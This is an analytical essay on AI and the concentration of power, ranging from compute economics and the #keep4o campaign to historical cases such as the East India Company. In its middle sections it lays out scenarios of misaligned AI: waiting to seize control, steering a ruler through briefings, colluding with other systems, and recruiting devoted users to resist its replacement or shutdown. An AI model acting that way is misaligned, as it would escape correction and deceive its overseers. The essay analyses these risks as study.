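If AI progress came mainly from chips, the company with the most chips could expect to stay ahead, whereas a lead based on ideas would last only until others had them too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) concludes that better algorithms account for most of the recent gains in capability, but that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has seen data that outsiders have not.

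Part of the evidence compares pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, with a later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining error, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower error of 0.876 but scored only 137. Improving the later stage can therefore raise a model's capability more than improving pretraining. The later stage also uses chips, however, so the comparison doesn't show that it was cheap.

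Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. As noted earlier, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second and costs about $2 an hour. If the chips run at 40 per cent of that speed, 10²⁶ calculations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Many companies and most governments could afford that, but they would find it much harder to pay for the experiments before the final run, or for the chips to serve hundreds of millions of customers afterwards.

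These figures are encouraging for followers but a problem for regulators who plan to watch only the largest training runs. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would miss some capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that international agreements based on monitoring big computing clusters could fail for the same reason. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶.

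A runaway lead is more likely if a company can keep improving its algorithms without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some improvements help only in large training runs. In his invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Past progress in algorithms may therefore have depended partly on runs getting bigger, in which case it would slow down if they stopped growing. Davidson thinks this effect is real but small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and runs don't grow much in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data needed to check this.

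### How followers catch up

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 cost an estimated $480 million to train. If the cost of matching it fell threefold each year, a follower would need about $53 million two years later, or less than $5 million if the cost fell tenfold each year.

Followers can also copy a leader more directly by hiring its staff, reading its published research, or training their own model on the answers of a better one, which is known as distillation. Once a developer releases a good open-weight model, thousands of others can build on it without repeating the work. DeepSeek's 2025 model is one example of an outsider nearly catching up.

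Competition also makes it hard to charge monopoly prices for long. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI offered a mid-sized version of GPT-5.6 that performed about as well as its previous flagship, GPT-5.5, at half the price. This price cut didn't depend on another company copying the flagship, but a company with no competitors to fear would probably have been slower to undercut itself.

All of this gives followers the capabilities the leader had some months ago. That is enough to stop a company from monopolising an ordinary service such as translation, where customers may not care about having the best model. It offers less protection in hacking or weapons research, where a slightly better system might defeat a slightly worse one. The public also may not see the leader's best system. METR identified three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but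 had not released. Comparing products on sale can therefore make a follower look closer to the leader than it is.

Catching up three months later also matters less if growth is accelerating, because the same delay leaves the follower further behind each time. Anyone who relies on open-weight models as a safeguard is therefore assuming that progress won't accelerate very sharply.

### Outgrowing the world

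In the most extreme economic scenario, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world combined without having to attack anyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives reasons to expect very fast growth. Each year, the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times, algorithms have become about 3 times more efficient, and improvements made after pretraining have added roughly another factor of 3. Together, these gains are equivalent to training compute growing more than 30-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. The paper concludes that once AI does as much research as people do, a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years.

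If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 per cent a year because of AI, while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, it would have half of world output after about 5 years and 90 per cent after about 14. By then it could buy or build almost anything it needed, and other countries would have little to offer it or threaten it with.

This result depends on the other countries' growth rates never catching up. If they also began growing by 30 per cent three years later, the leading country's share would stop rising at about 40 per cent. That would make it very powerful, but the United States had an economy of roughly that relative size after the Second World War and still needed allies.

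A country growing fast through AI would still need imports, such as chips from Taiwan and minerals from many places, so its suppliers could demand a share of the gains or refuse to sell. It might eventually make everything itself, but building that industry would take time. Economic output is also an imperfect measure of power, since a much poorer country with nuclear weapons can still deter an attack. A permanent lead seems possible if the technology stays secret for a decade or more, but the record of AI so far gives little reason to expect such secrecy.

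### First claims in space

A lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so whoever controlled energy and materials elsewhere in the solar system could become far richer than any country today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab these resources among the challenges that fast progress would bring, and it recommends working on space property law before those races start.

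A short lead in reaching space might give little advantage, despite the worry that machines there could build more machines and let the first to arrive expand before anyone else got there. If the machines doubled in number every year, a three-month head start would give the leader only 1.19 times as many as its rival, and the two would split any territory they both expanded into about 54 to 46. The head start would decide who got the territory only if the first claim gave its owner a right to all of it, or if the leader could shoot down everyone who came later.

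The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, although governments disagree about whether a company may own what it mines there. A dominant power could ignore the treaty, but it would still have to launch its machines from Earth, where others could see the launches and object, and it might wait years for any benefit. A group strong enough to overcome these obstacles would probably be in control on Earth already, so expanding into space looks more like a way to extend a lead than to gain one.

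### What 272 experts thought

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues shows how seriously specialists take the centralisation of power. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them correct misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most famous. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. They rated the severity only of risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic.

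The experts gave power centralisation an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. The highest-rated risks scored 3.49, so the order at the top means very little. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation by 2030 at 18 per cent (confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8) if governments and companies carried on as usual, and at 11 per cent with sensible, affordable precautions. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included this one, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. One reasoned that the companies developing AI "are often best positioned to capture its benefits" and that the resulting advantage is self-reinforcing.

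These numbers are a better measure of concern than a forecast of events. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them volunteers, who may be more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. About 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that panel members disagreed especially widely on risks with no historical record, including this one.

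The definition the experts received was also much broader than extreme concentration of power. It covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and rising inequality, and it did not require the concentration to be irreversible. An expert who expected five or six companies to become enormously rich and keep overtaking one another for decades could reasonably have given this risk a high rating.

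## AI systems that win human supporters of their own

A company that stays ahead of its competitors still needs people to accept its systems. Some users go further and defend a particular system, even against the company that made it. Such support could increase a system's power, but how much, and who benefits, depends on why people give it.

When a speechwriter drafts with a chatbot, the chatbot is a tool, and any resulting power belongs to the speechwriter or to an operator who has secretly biased it. A user who campaigns to keep a favourite model available is defending something they value, and this can happen even if the model has no goals of its own. An AI with its own goals could rely on people to run errands, post its messages or keep copies of it, whether or not they knew whom they were helping. Bales (2024) points out in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that an AI with money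 could direct human labour simply by employing people.

These cases can look the same from the outside. Someone who copies a model onto a private server might be studying it, rescuing an AI companion or carrying out the model's plan. An investigator could tell them apart only by finding out whose goals the help served and whether the system had done anything to obtain it.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

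OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over the first nine days. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as the others to use the language of rights (27.7 against 14.9 per cent).

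The protest lasted much longer than that. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, from only 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 per cent said no other model could replace it. In 46 per cent of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 per cent they wanted access to the model. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, and had not finished checking its reliability, so the percentages are approximate.

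On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered more of the warmth people had asked for. Campaigners in the #keep4o movement demanded continued access, a public apology and the release of the model's weights (its trained parameters) in their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). They asked American regulators to investigate and threatened to cancel their subscriptions together.

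They also called the 0.1 per cent figure misleading, because most of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI did count all of them, 0.1 per cent would still be about 800,000 people a day. According to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*, the main petition had 21,900 signatures in mid-February, less than 3 per cent of that number.

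OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* describes the campaign that followed. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least a promise not to delete them. By October the main petition had 23,930 signatures, but a separate one for open weights had only 472. OpenAI had not replied. Outside developers can still build on some versions of GPT-4o, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

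### What attachment can and cannot achieve

The campaign succeeded when it was easy for OpenAI to give in. In August 2025, OpenAI could satisfy its angriest customers by restoring a model it already had. By the following February, it had spent months improving the replacements and moving people onto them. It had also been switching some emotional conversations to other models, whichever model the user had selected. The supporters had no copy of GPT-4o, so they could only ask OpenAI to keep it available.

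Releasing the weights would have permanently removed OpenAI's ability to retire the model, even if it discovered a serious danger. Wu found that supporters asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes open weights, in only 3.5 per cent of the posts containing a demand.

Nothing in these studies suggests that GPT-4o was trying to recruit defenders. A simpler explanation is that developers train models to give answers people like, and people defend what they like. This could still be a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) argues that such systems may stay in service longer than they should, and that regulators may need to act before attachment spreads. Several lawsuits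 allege that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. Its supporters object that calling their attachment an illness is insulting and ignores disabled users who rely on the model.

The campaign overstated the evidence that its growth was inevitable. Its press release cited Lai as proof that users who lose a choice are twice as likely to join the resistance. But Lai compared the wording of posts that already carried the hashtag, and that comparison cannot show why anyone joined. The most striking figure, that 51.6 per cent of posts using words such as "forced" also demanded rights, was based on only 31 posts.

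### Groups that speak for AI systems

Some people want to protect AI systems for the systems' own sake. Michael Samadi, a Texan businessman, founded the United Foundation for AI Rights in December 2024 after conversations with a chatbot (Crouse, 2025, *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks*). Libero's *Sì, le IA hanno una coscienza* traces his interest to an afternoon when ChatGPT's voice mode laughed at a sarcastic remark and then apologised. The foundation collects conversations as evidence against shutting down models that display a personality, including GPT-4o.

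ITC.ua's *An AI rights advocacy group consisting of humans and AI has emerged* describes a group that claims to have three human members and seven AI members, and says that AI systems asked for its creation. The AI members ran on GPT-4o, and one of them, called Maya, wrote all or part of many of the group's blog posts. This looks like an AI organising its own supporters, but a chatbot may also ask for rights because its user keeps raising the subject. OpenAI could have altered or withdrawn all seven AI members at once, so they were hardly an independent political force.

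For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts to find out what chatbots were leading people to do. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes the people Lopez found, who posted on behalf of AI personas that claimed to be sentient and preached a quasi-religion of "The Spiral". According to *Persona Parasitology*, such personas spread from one user or model to another, partly through text that people pass on.

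Chain letters survive because some versions persuade readers to copy them, and a persona that prompts users to share it could spread the same way, without having goals of its own. One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that the helpers may be misguided altruists who believe they are aiding fellow beings in danger. People who believe this may resist a shutdown whether or not the system is harmful. Lopez went looking for these accounts, so the search is weak evidence of how common they are.

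Opponents of AI rights appear better organised. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) warns against replacing people with machines and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. According to GPS Daily's *Left right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, the declaration's signatories include a teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and its demands include a ban on legal personhood for AI. Personhood could greatly affect who holds power, since an AI that owned property could pay human helpers without its operator's permission. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to frontier systems would be unjustified and disastrous.

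Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would let people suspend a dangerous AI even if it had rights, provided its weights and state were saved so that the suspension could be reversed. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. But a suspended system is less safely contained than a deleted one if it has determined supporters, who could keep campaigning to switch it back on, or steal it.

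### Persuasion and biased advice

An AI could also win support for somebody else. Biased advice can do this without an argument, whereas persuasion tries to change a person's mind about a question they know is under discussion. Suppose a minister asks an AI adviser for five ways to regulate data centres, and it leaves out the option its developer dislikes most. Every sentence in the answer could be accurate, and the minister would have no obvious reason to complain.

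*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an experimental study, cites earlier evidence that conversations with AI can durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. It also cites a finding that larger models bring diminishing returns when persuading with a single political message. If so, the company with the biggest model would have only a modest advantage in writing leaflets. The same might not hold for conversations that continue for months.

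Even a weak influence could matter if many people used the same system. If 40 per cent of voters consulted one assistant and it changed the vote of one user in 50, 0.8 per cent of all votes would move from one side to the other and the margin would change by 1.6 percentage points. That could decide a close election, although rival assistants with different biases could partly cancel out the effect.

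Supporters can also spread the message. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes campaigns in which a central organiser chooses what to say and when, AI writes the posts, and real people approve and publish them from their own accounts. Filters that look for fake accounts would miss these posts. Recruiting people is the expensive part, so organisers may ask supporters to report the political leanings of friends and family.

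Attachment to an AI could make that recruitment much easier. A company might have its chatbot encourage loyal users to oppose a regulation, and a government might demand that the chatbot promote government propaganda to them. An AI with its own goals could ask devoted users to resist its replacement. The operator would usually have the advantage over the AI because it can rewrite the system's instructions. GPT-4o's defenders alleged that after announcing the model's retirement, OpenAI instructed it to describe the move to a newer model as positive and safe. If so, OpenAI was using GPT-4o's influence over users to weaken their support for keeping it.

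Auditors could look for biased advice by asking several companies' models the same question, or by swapping the names of the parties and checking whether the recommendation changes. Bias is harder to detect when it appears only for certain users, as it could in a model with a secret loyalty.

### Who rules after an AI-assisted seizure?

A person who seizes power with the help of a misaligned AI may end up handing that power to the AI. Most people would oppose the seizure, so the plotter cannot ask many of them to inspect or restrain the system. The plotter also has to give the AI access to weapons and communications, probably in a hurry, and it could use that access to take power for itself.

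The opposing view is that a successful seizure of power would show the AI was obedient. If the AI could have kept control of the country but gave it to the person who asked for it, the new ruler would have more reason to trust the AI than before.

A ruler staying in charge makes it more likely that the AI is obedient, but how much more likely depends on whether a misaligned AI would have revealed itself immediately. Suppose the AI had a 70 per cent chance of being obedient beforehand, and that an obedient AI always leaves the ruler in charge. If a misaligned AI would openly take over nine times out of ten, the ruler staying in charge raises the chance of obedience to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.1), or about 96 per cent. If it would wait nine times out of ten, the chance rises only to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.9), or about 72 per cent.

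A misaligned AI might have good reasons to keep a human ruler in place for a time. Foreign governments would expect to deal with a human leader, and the remaining officials might obey a person but not a machine. Bales argues that an AI has most reason to control people when it is strong enough to do so but still needs their labour or considers their resistance a threat. A ruler would be useful to it during that period. Later the AI might ignore or get rid of the ruler.

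A ruler whose only advisers and guards are AI systems would have trouble testing their loyalty. If the guards arrest a minister on the ruler's orders, that is little evidence of loyalty, because a misaligned AI waiting for a chance to act against the ruler would also obey any order that didn't weaken its position. A better test would be to order the system to hand half the guards to another developer's AI, or to let human engineers examine it and switch off part of it. But if the same system carries out the order and reports the result, the ruler cannot be sure that anything happened.

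A ruler could check that the AI is obedient by relying on people who have their own sources of information and the means to switch the system off. But those people could also stop the ruler, and replacing soldiers and officials with AI was supposed to remove that restraint. A ruler would therefore struggle to verify the AI's obedience while escaping human checks.

The ruler might never discover who was in charge. Bales notes that one way to exercise power over people is to shape their beliefs and preferences until they want what you want. An AI that wrote every briefing could let the ruler make every decision and still get the decisions it preferred. For everyone else, it might make little immediate difference whether the ruler or the AI was in control, since they would have lost their influence either way. It could matter more later, because a human ruler will die or might relent, while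 an AI might do neither.

### When AI systems take different sides

AI systems may have no common interest. Two systems with different goals might each gain more from helping a group of people than from helping each other. Bales suggests that where no single system dominates, people could ally with some systems against others. Even weaker systems under human control would narrow the gap in power between people and a stronger AI, and the risk of retaliation might make trade more attractive to that AI than force.

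A conspiracy among AI systems would also be fragile, because any member could expose the rest in return for a reward. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals by some researchers to pay misaligned systems to cooperate. People can back their promises with courts and contracts, but systems plotting to break the law would have to trust partners that were deceiving everyone else.

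This protection weakens as AI becomes more capable. If two systems much smarter than any person accused each other of plotting, people might not be able to tell which was honest. The systems might also find ways to guarantee each other a share of power that no human government would offer. According to Bales, their cooperation would depend partly on whether people have anything to offer and whether AI systems can cooperate better with one another than with humans.

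If a ruler's guards were all copies of one AI model, rivalry between companies' models would not protect the ruler. The copies would probably share whatever goals their training had produced, and none would have an obvious reason to inform on the others. Guards from several developers would be safer for the ruler, but they might also be safer for the opposition, which would need to win over only some of them.

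## Historical cases of technology and concentrated power

Nobody has yet ruled a country through AI guards and officials, so the nearest evidence comes from earlier technologies and resources that gave a few people unusual power. For each case, we consider what the technology or resource let those people do, whom they still needed, what conflict followed, and what ended or limited their power.

### The East India Company

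In 1600 Queen Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants, the East India Company, a monopoly on English trade with most of Asia. Mukunda compares today's AI companies with the East India Company because it went from trading to governing. It minted coins, collected taxes and ran courts. Its soldiers swore loyalty to the Company instead of the Crown, and eventually numbered about 260,000, roughly twice as many as Britain's army had.

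No single invention explains the East India Company's rise to power in Bengal. Robins (2012), in *The Corporation That Changed the World*, attributes much of its success to its structure. Bengal's rulers and merchants relied on personal loyalties, while the Company could pursue the same goals whoever worked for it. At Plassey in 1757, its 3,000 infantry, only a third of them British, defeated a Bengali army of perhaps 50,000. The aftermath shows how quickly backers can lose their hold over those they help into power. Before the battle, the Company had plotted with Mir Jafar, a senior Bengali soldier, and with the Jagat Seths, the most powerful bankers in northern India, who thought they could control the Company afterwards. Mir Jafar became ruler, but the Company removed him three years later. In 1763 his successor's side beheaded the Jagat Seths for helping the British.

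In 1764 the Company won another victory at Buxar, with 7,000 troops against nearly 40,000, according to the National Army Museum. The Mughal emperor then gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Robert Clive, the Company's commander, expected the taxes to raise 25 million rupees a year, leaving 12 million (about £1.65 million) after costs. The Company spent much of this surplus on Bengali cloth to sell in Britain, so Bengal was in effect paying for its own exports. With rival buyers gone, the Company's agents could also force weavers to accept very low prices. Mukunda notes that the Company raised taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people.

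According to Open's *The First Predator*, 250 East India Company clerks and 20,000 Indian soldiers became the effective rulers of Bengal. The clerks could not have run such a large territory alone. Robert Clive left local officials to collect the taxes, and the historian Tirthankar Roy, quoted by The Victorian Web, argues that the Company's trade would have failed without thousands of Indian merchants, bankers and artisans. In 1780, three Indian powers could have defeated the Company completely if their alliance had held, according to the Lowy Institute's *Original corporate raiders*, a review of William Dalrymple's history of the Company.

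The Company also needed the support of the British Parliament, which could end its privileges when its charter came up for renewal. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2017) counts 57 members of the House of Commons who represented the Company in 1784 and 101 in 1805, about 10 and 15 per cent of the total. Mukunda puts the share at nearly a quarter in the 1770s, but includes every member who held Company shares or received payments from it. Such counts can overstate the Company's influence. According to *The East India Company and Religion, 1698-1858*, about 45 members by 1790 had come home rich from Company service, but they never acted as a group.

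Debt weakened the Company before any revolt did. Wars in India and new British taxes left it needing a £1.4 million government loan in 1773. In exchange, it had to recognise the British state's ultimate authority over its territories, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. From 1784, six government appointees monitored and directed its policies. Merchants in Liverpool and manufacturers in Manchester wanted to trade with India, and in 1813 Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on that trade. Bogart thinks luck played a part in the monopoly's end. In April 1812, 57 per cent of the Company's members of Parliament supported the government. A month later an assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, and after the next election only 28 per cent supported the new government.

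The Company still governed India in 1857, when its Indian soldiers rebelled. They objected to biting open new rifle cartridges because of a rumour that the grease came from animals sacred or forbidden in their religions. UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* attributes the wider revolt to high-handed and oppressive rule. The Company won the war with great brutality, but in 1858 Parliament transferred its territories and army to the Crown, which gave Indians no control over their government. Robins adds that shareholders kept a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 per cent until 1874, and that Indian taxpayers then paid to buy them out. A state that takes over a dangerously powerful company may end private rule but keep the power for itself.

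### American railways and Standard Oil

In the late nineteenth century, many American farmers could reach distant markets by only one railway, which could charge them more for a short journey than for a longer one between cities where it had competitors. Railway companies gave politicians free travel. In 1872 newspapers revealed that insiders at Crédit Mobilier, the construction company for the Union Pacific line, had sold cheap shares to members of Congress.

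Standard Oil used the railways to dominate oil refining. John D. Rockefeller founded the company in 1870, and about ten years later it refined around 90 per cent of American oil. It shipped so much that railways gave it secret discounts. Under a scheme in 1872, the refiners involved would also have received part of what the railways charged their rivals. For example, a railway that charged $2 a barrel might return $1 to Standard on each of Standard's own barrels and pay it another $1 for each barrel a rival shipped. The rival would then pay twice as much as Standard for transport, and half of that payment would go to Standard. Oil producers refused to sell to the refiners in the scheme, and Pennsylvania cancelled the scheme's charter within months. By then Rockefeller had bought most of the competing refineries in Cleveland.

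Google and Amazon both supply Anthropic and compete with it, which puts them in a slightly similar position today. But Anthropic has disclosed its arrangements with them to investors and can switch between suppliers.

In 1877, after repeated wage cuts, about 100,000 American railway workers went on strike and halted much of the country's freight. Some militiamen in Pittsburgh sided with the strikers, so the state brought in troops from Philadelphia. The Philadelphia troops killed about 20 people, and a crowd then burned the railway's buildings. Federal soldiers eventually helped to end the strike. With automated trains, the strike would have had little effect, and with robot soldiers, the state would not have had to worry about militiamen sympathising with their neighbours.

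American lawmakers and courts were slow to restrain the railways and Standard Oil. Several states capped railway rates in the 1870s. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that states could not regulate journeys across their borders, Congress created a federal regulator. In 1890 it passed the Sherman Act, which outlawed monopolisation, but the Supreme Court did not order the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies until 1911. By then, new oil fields and competitors had cut its share of refining to about two-thirds. Rockefeller owned shares in all the successor companies and became richer as their share prices rose.

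The outcome of the Standard Oil case gives some reason to hope that antitrust law will restrain AI companies, but the 21-year delay is worrying. If AI progress accelerated sharply, a company could gain a decisive lead long before a court reached a verdict. A future government might also use a dominant company's AI to gather evidence and advise its lawyers, whereas the American government didn't rely on Standard Oil for either.

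### Mass armies, votes and taxes

Railways increased the number of people rulers needed to fight wars, because a state with railways could move and supply far more soldiers than one that depended on roads and horses. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, examined thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways significantly increased the size of armies. In the late twentieth century, long-range precision weapons made mass armies less attractive again.

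A ruler who needs huge numbers of people to fight has a reason to offer them something. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes a working paper by the economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, which says that elites provided more public goods, took less for themselves and tried to give the population a common national identity. Schools that taught a common language could also teach obedience, so the last policy was not necessarily generous. Alesina, Reich and Riboni date the change from the late eighteenth century, when states began to replace mercenaries with conscripts. However, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage find little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in how many people states mobilised.

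The link between mass armies and taxes on the rich is stronger. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage compared twenty countries over two centuries. Countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top rates of income tax much more than countries that did not. The top American rate went from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage attribute these increases to a widespread sense that if the government forced poor men to fight, it was fair to take more from rich people who stayed at home and in some cases profited from the war. Extending the vote did not have a comparable effect on its own, which is a reason to doubt that voters will heavily tax the owners of AI simply because they can.

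The link between mass warfare and voting rights is looser. Britain gave the vote to almost all men and many women in 1918, after two years of conscription, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a mass war, while Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union raised enormous armies and allowed their soldiers no real political choice.

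The United States is also a rough example of what happens when a government needs fewer soldiers. Conscription ended in 1973, and the top income tax rate fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988, though there were other reasons for the tax cut. 18-year-olds kept the vote. Rights granted in return for military service can evidently outlast the need for soldiers, at least while the state still needs the same people as workers and taxpayers.

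### Oil revenue and autocracy

Drago and Laine model their intelligence curse on oil, which can make a ruler less dependent on taxpayers. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. It also finds robust evidence that, under certain conditions, petroleum is associated with the start of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. The regimes' longer survival is usually explained by oil money, which lets a ruler keep taxes low and still pay supporters generously.

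Haber and Menaldo (2008), however, found in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with less democracy. They compared each country with its own past rather than with other countries. Saudi Arabia and Denmark, for example, differ in many ways besides oil, so comparing them reveals little about oil's effect. The 2011 published version calls such hidden, lasting differences between countries the most serious source of bias in earlier research.

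In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the published analysis with the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. The data began in 1800, but no country produced $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often. When they raised the threshold for counting as an oil producer to $500 per person, the other countries did so five times as often.

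They trace the change to the 1970s, when oil became much more valuable and governments across the developing world nationalised their oil industries. Seven international companies had previously kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Once governments received this money, it could help dictators stay in power.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Haber and Menaldo examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and found that most had become more democratic over time. They concluded that resources had helped democracy or made no difference to it in 45 of them. Andersen and Ross objected that countries without oil had become democratic much faster, so the oil states might have done the same without oil. Their argument is stronger, and their result holds whichever year between 1982 and 1990 they choose as the turning point. However, Ross was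 partly defending his own earlier work, and the period after 1980 is short.

If the explanation is right, AI's effect on democracy may depend on who receives the profits. Money that stays with Nvidia or Anthropic does not free a president from relying on taxpayers, but a government that owned the leading AI companies, or taxed them heavily, could rely on that income instead, as oil states did after nationalisation. The oil studies are mainly about dictatorships that failed to become democracies, so they are much weaker evidence that an established democracy would collapse.

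Even oil states needed workers. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and stopped most of the country's exports, and the shah fled a few weeks later.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing machines let farmers in early nineteenth-century England employ fewer people in winter. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began a wave of riots in the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. The riots spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities.

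Economic historians long suspected that threshing machines helped cause the riots, but a bad harvest, low incomes and news of revolutions abroad were also plausible causes. To measure the machines' role, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines recorded in agricultural surveys. They matched these to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of those with at least one.

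That comparison could mislead, because farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where machines were adopted. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and in Britain it was harder to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. Unrest could not have changed the soil, so the machines probably caused any extra riots on lighter soil, provided that soil did not affect rioting in some other way. Before 1830, soil made no clear difference to unrest.

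On this method, each recorded machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots from 1830 to 1832. The average parish had only 0.31 riots, and the simpler comparison gave an increase of less than 0.4 per machine. The larger figure seems implausible for a single machine, but most machines went unrecorded. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them, or 11 per cent. If the records captured about one machine in nine everywhere, each machine would account for roughly 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect.

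The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily leave for another job. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families kept animals. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method does not work well on smaller groups of parishes.

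The farmers had no army of their own, so they relied on the state's soldiers to put down the riots. A special commission passed 252 death sentences. The violence may still have achieved something, as Caprettini and Voth cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that links the riots to the parliamentary reform of 1832, although that reform gave few farm labourers the vote. According to the summary of a 2017 version of the study, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, areas with riots adopted and patented less new technology for decades. This finding deserves less weight because the main text of the published article omits it.

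Threshing machines removed the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties. Caprettini and Voth contrast this with recent automation, which has affected fewer people at a time and often created skilled jobs. AI would be more likely to cause similar unrest if it eliminated one common kind of work within a few years and the people who did it could find no other work. But rioters would probably achieve less by force, because a crowd would find a data centre much harder to disable than a machine in a barn, and the data centre's owner could move the work elsewhere.

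### The printing press

Some technologies make it harder for a few people to stay in control. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. In 1455 his financier, Johann Fust, sued him over unpaid loans and took much of his equipment. Workers who had learned the trade set up shops elsewhere, so Fust could not keep the technology to himself. By 1500 more than 200 European towns had a press.

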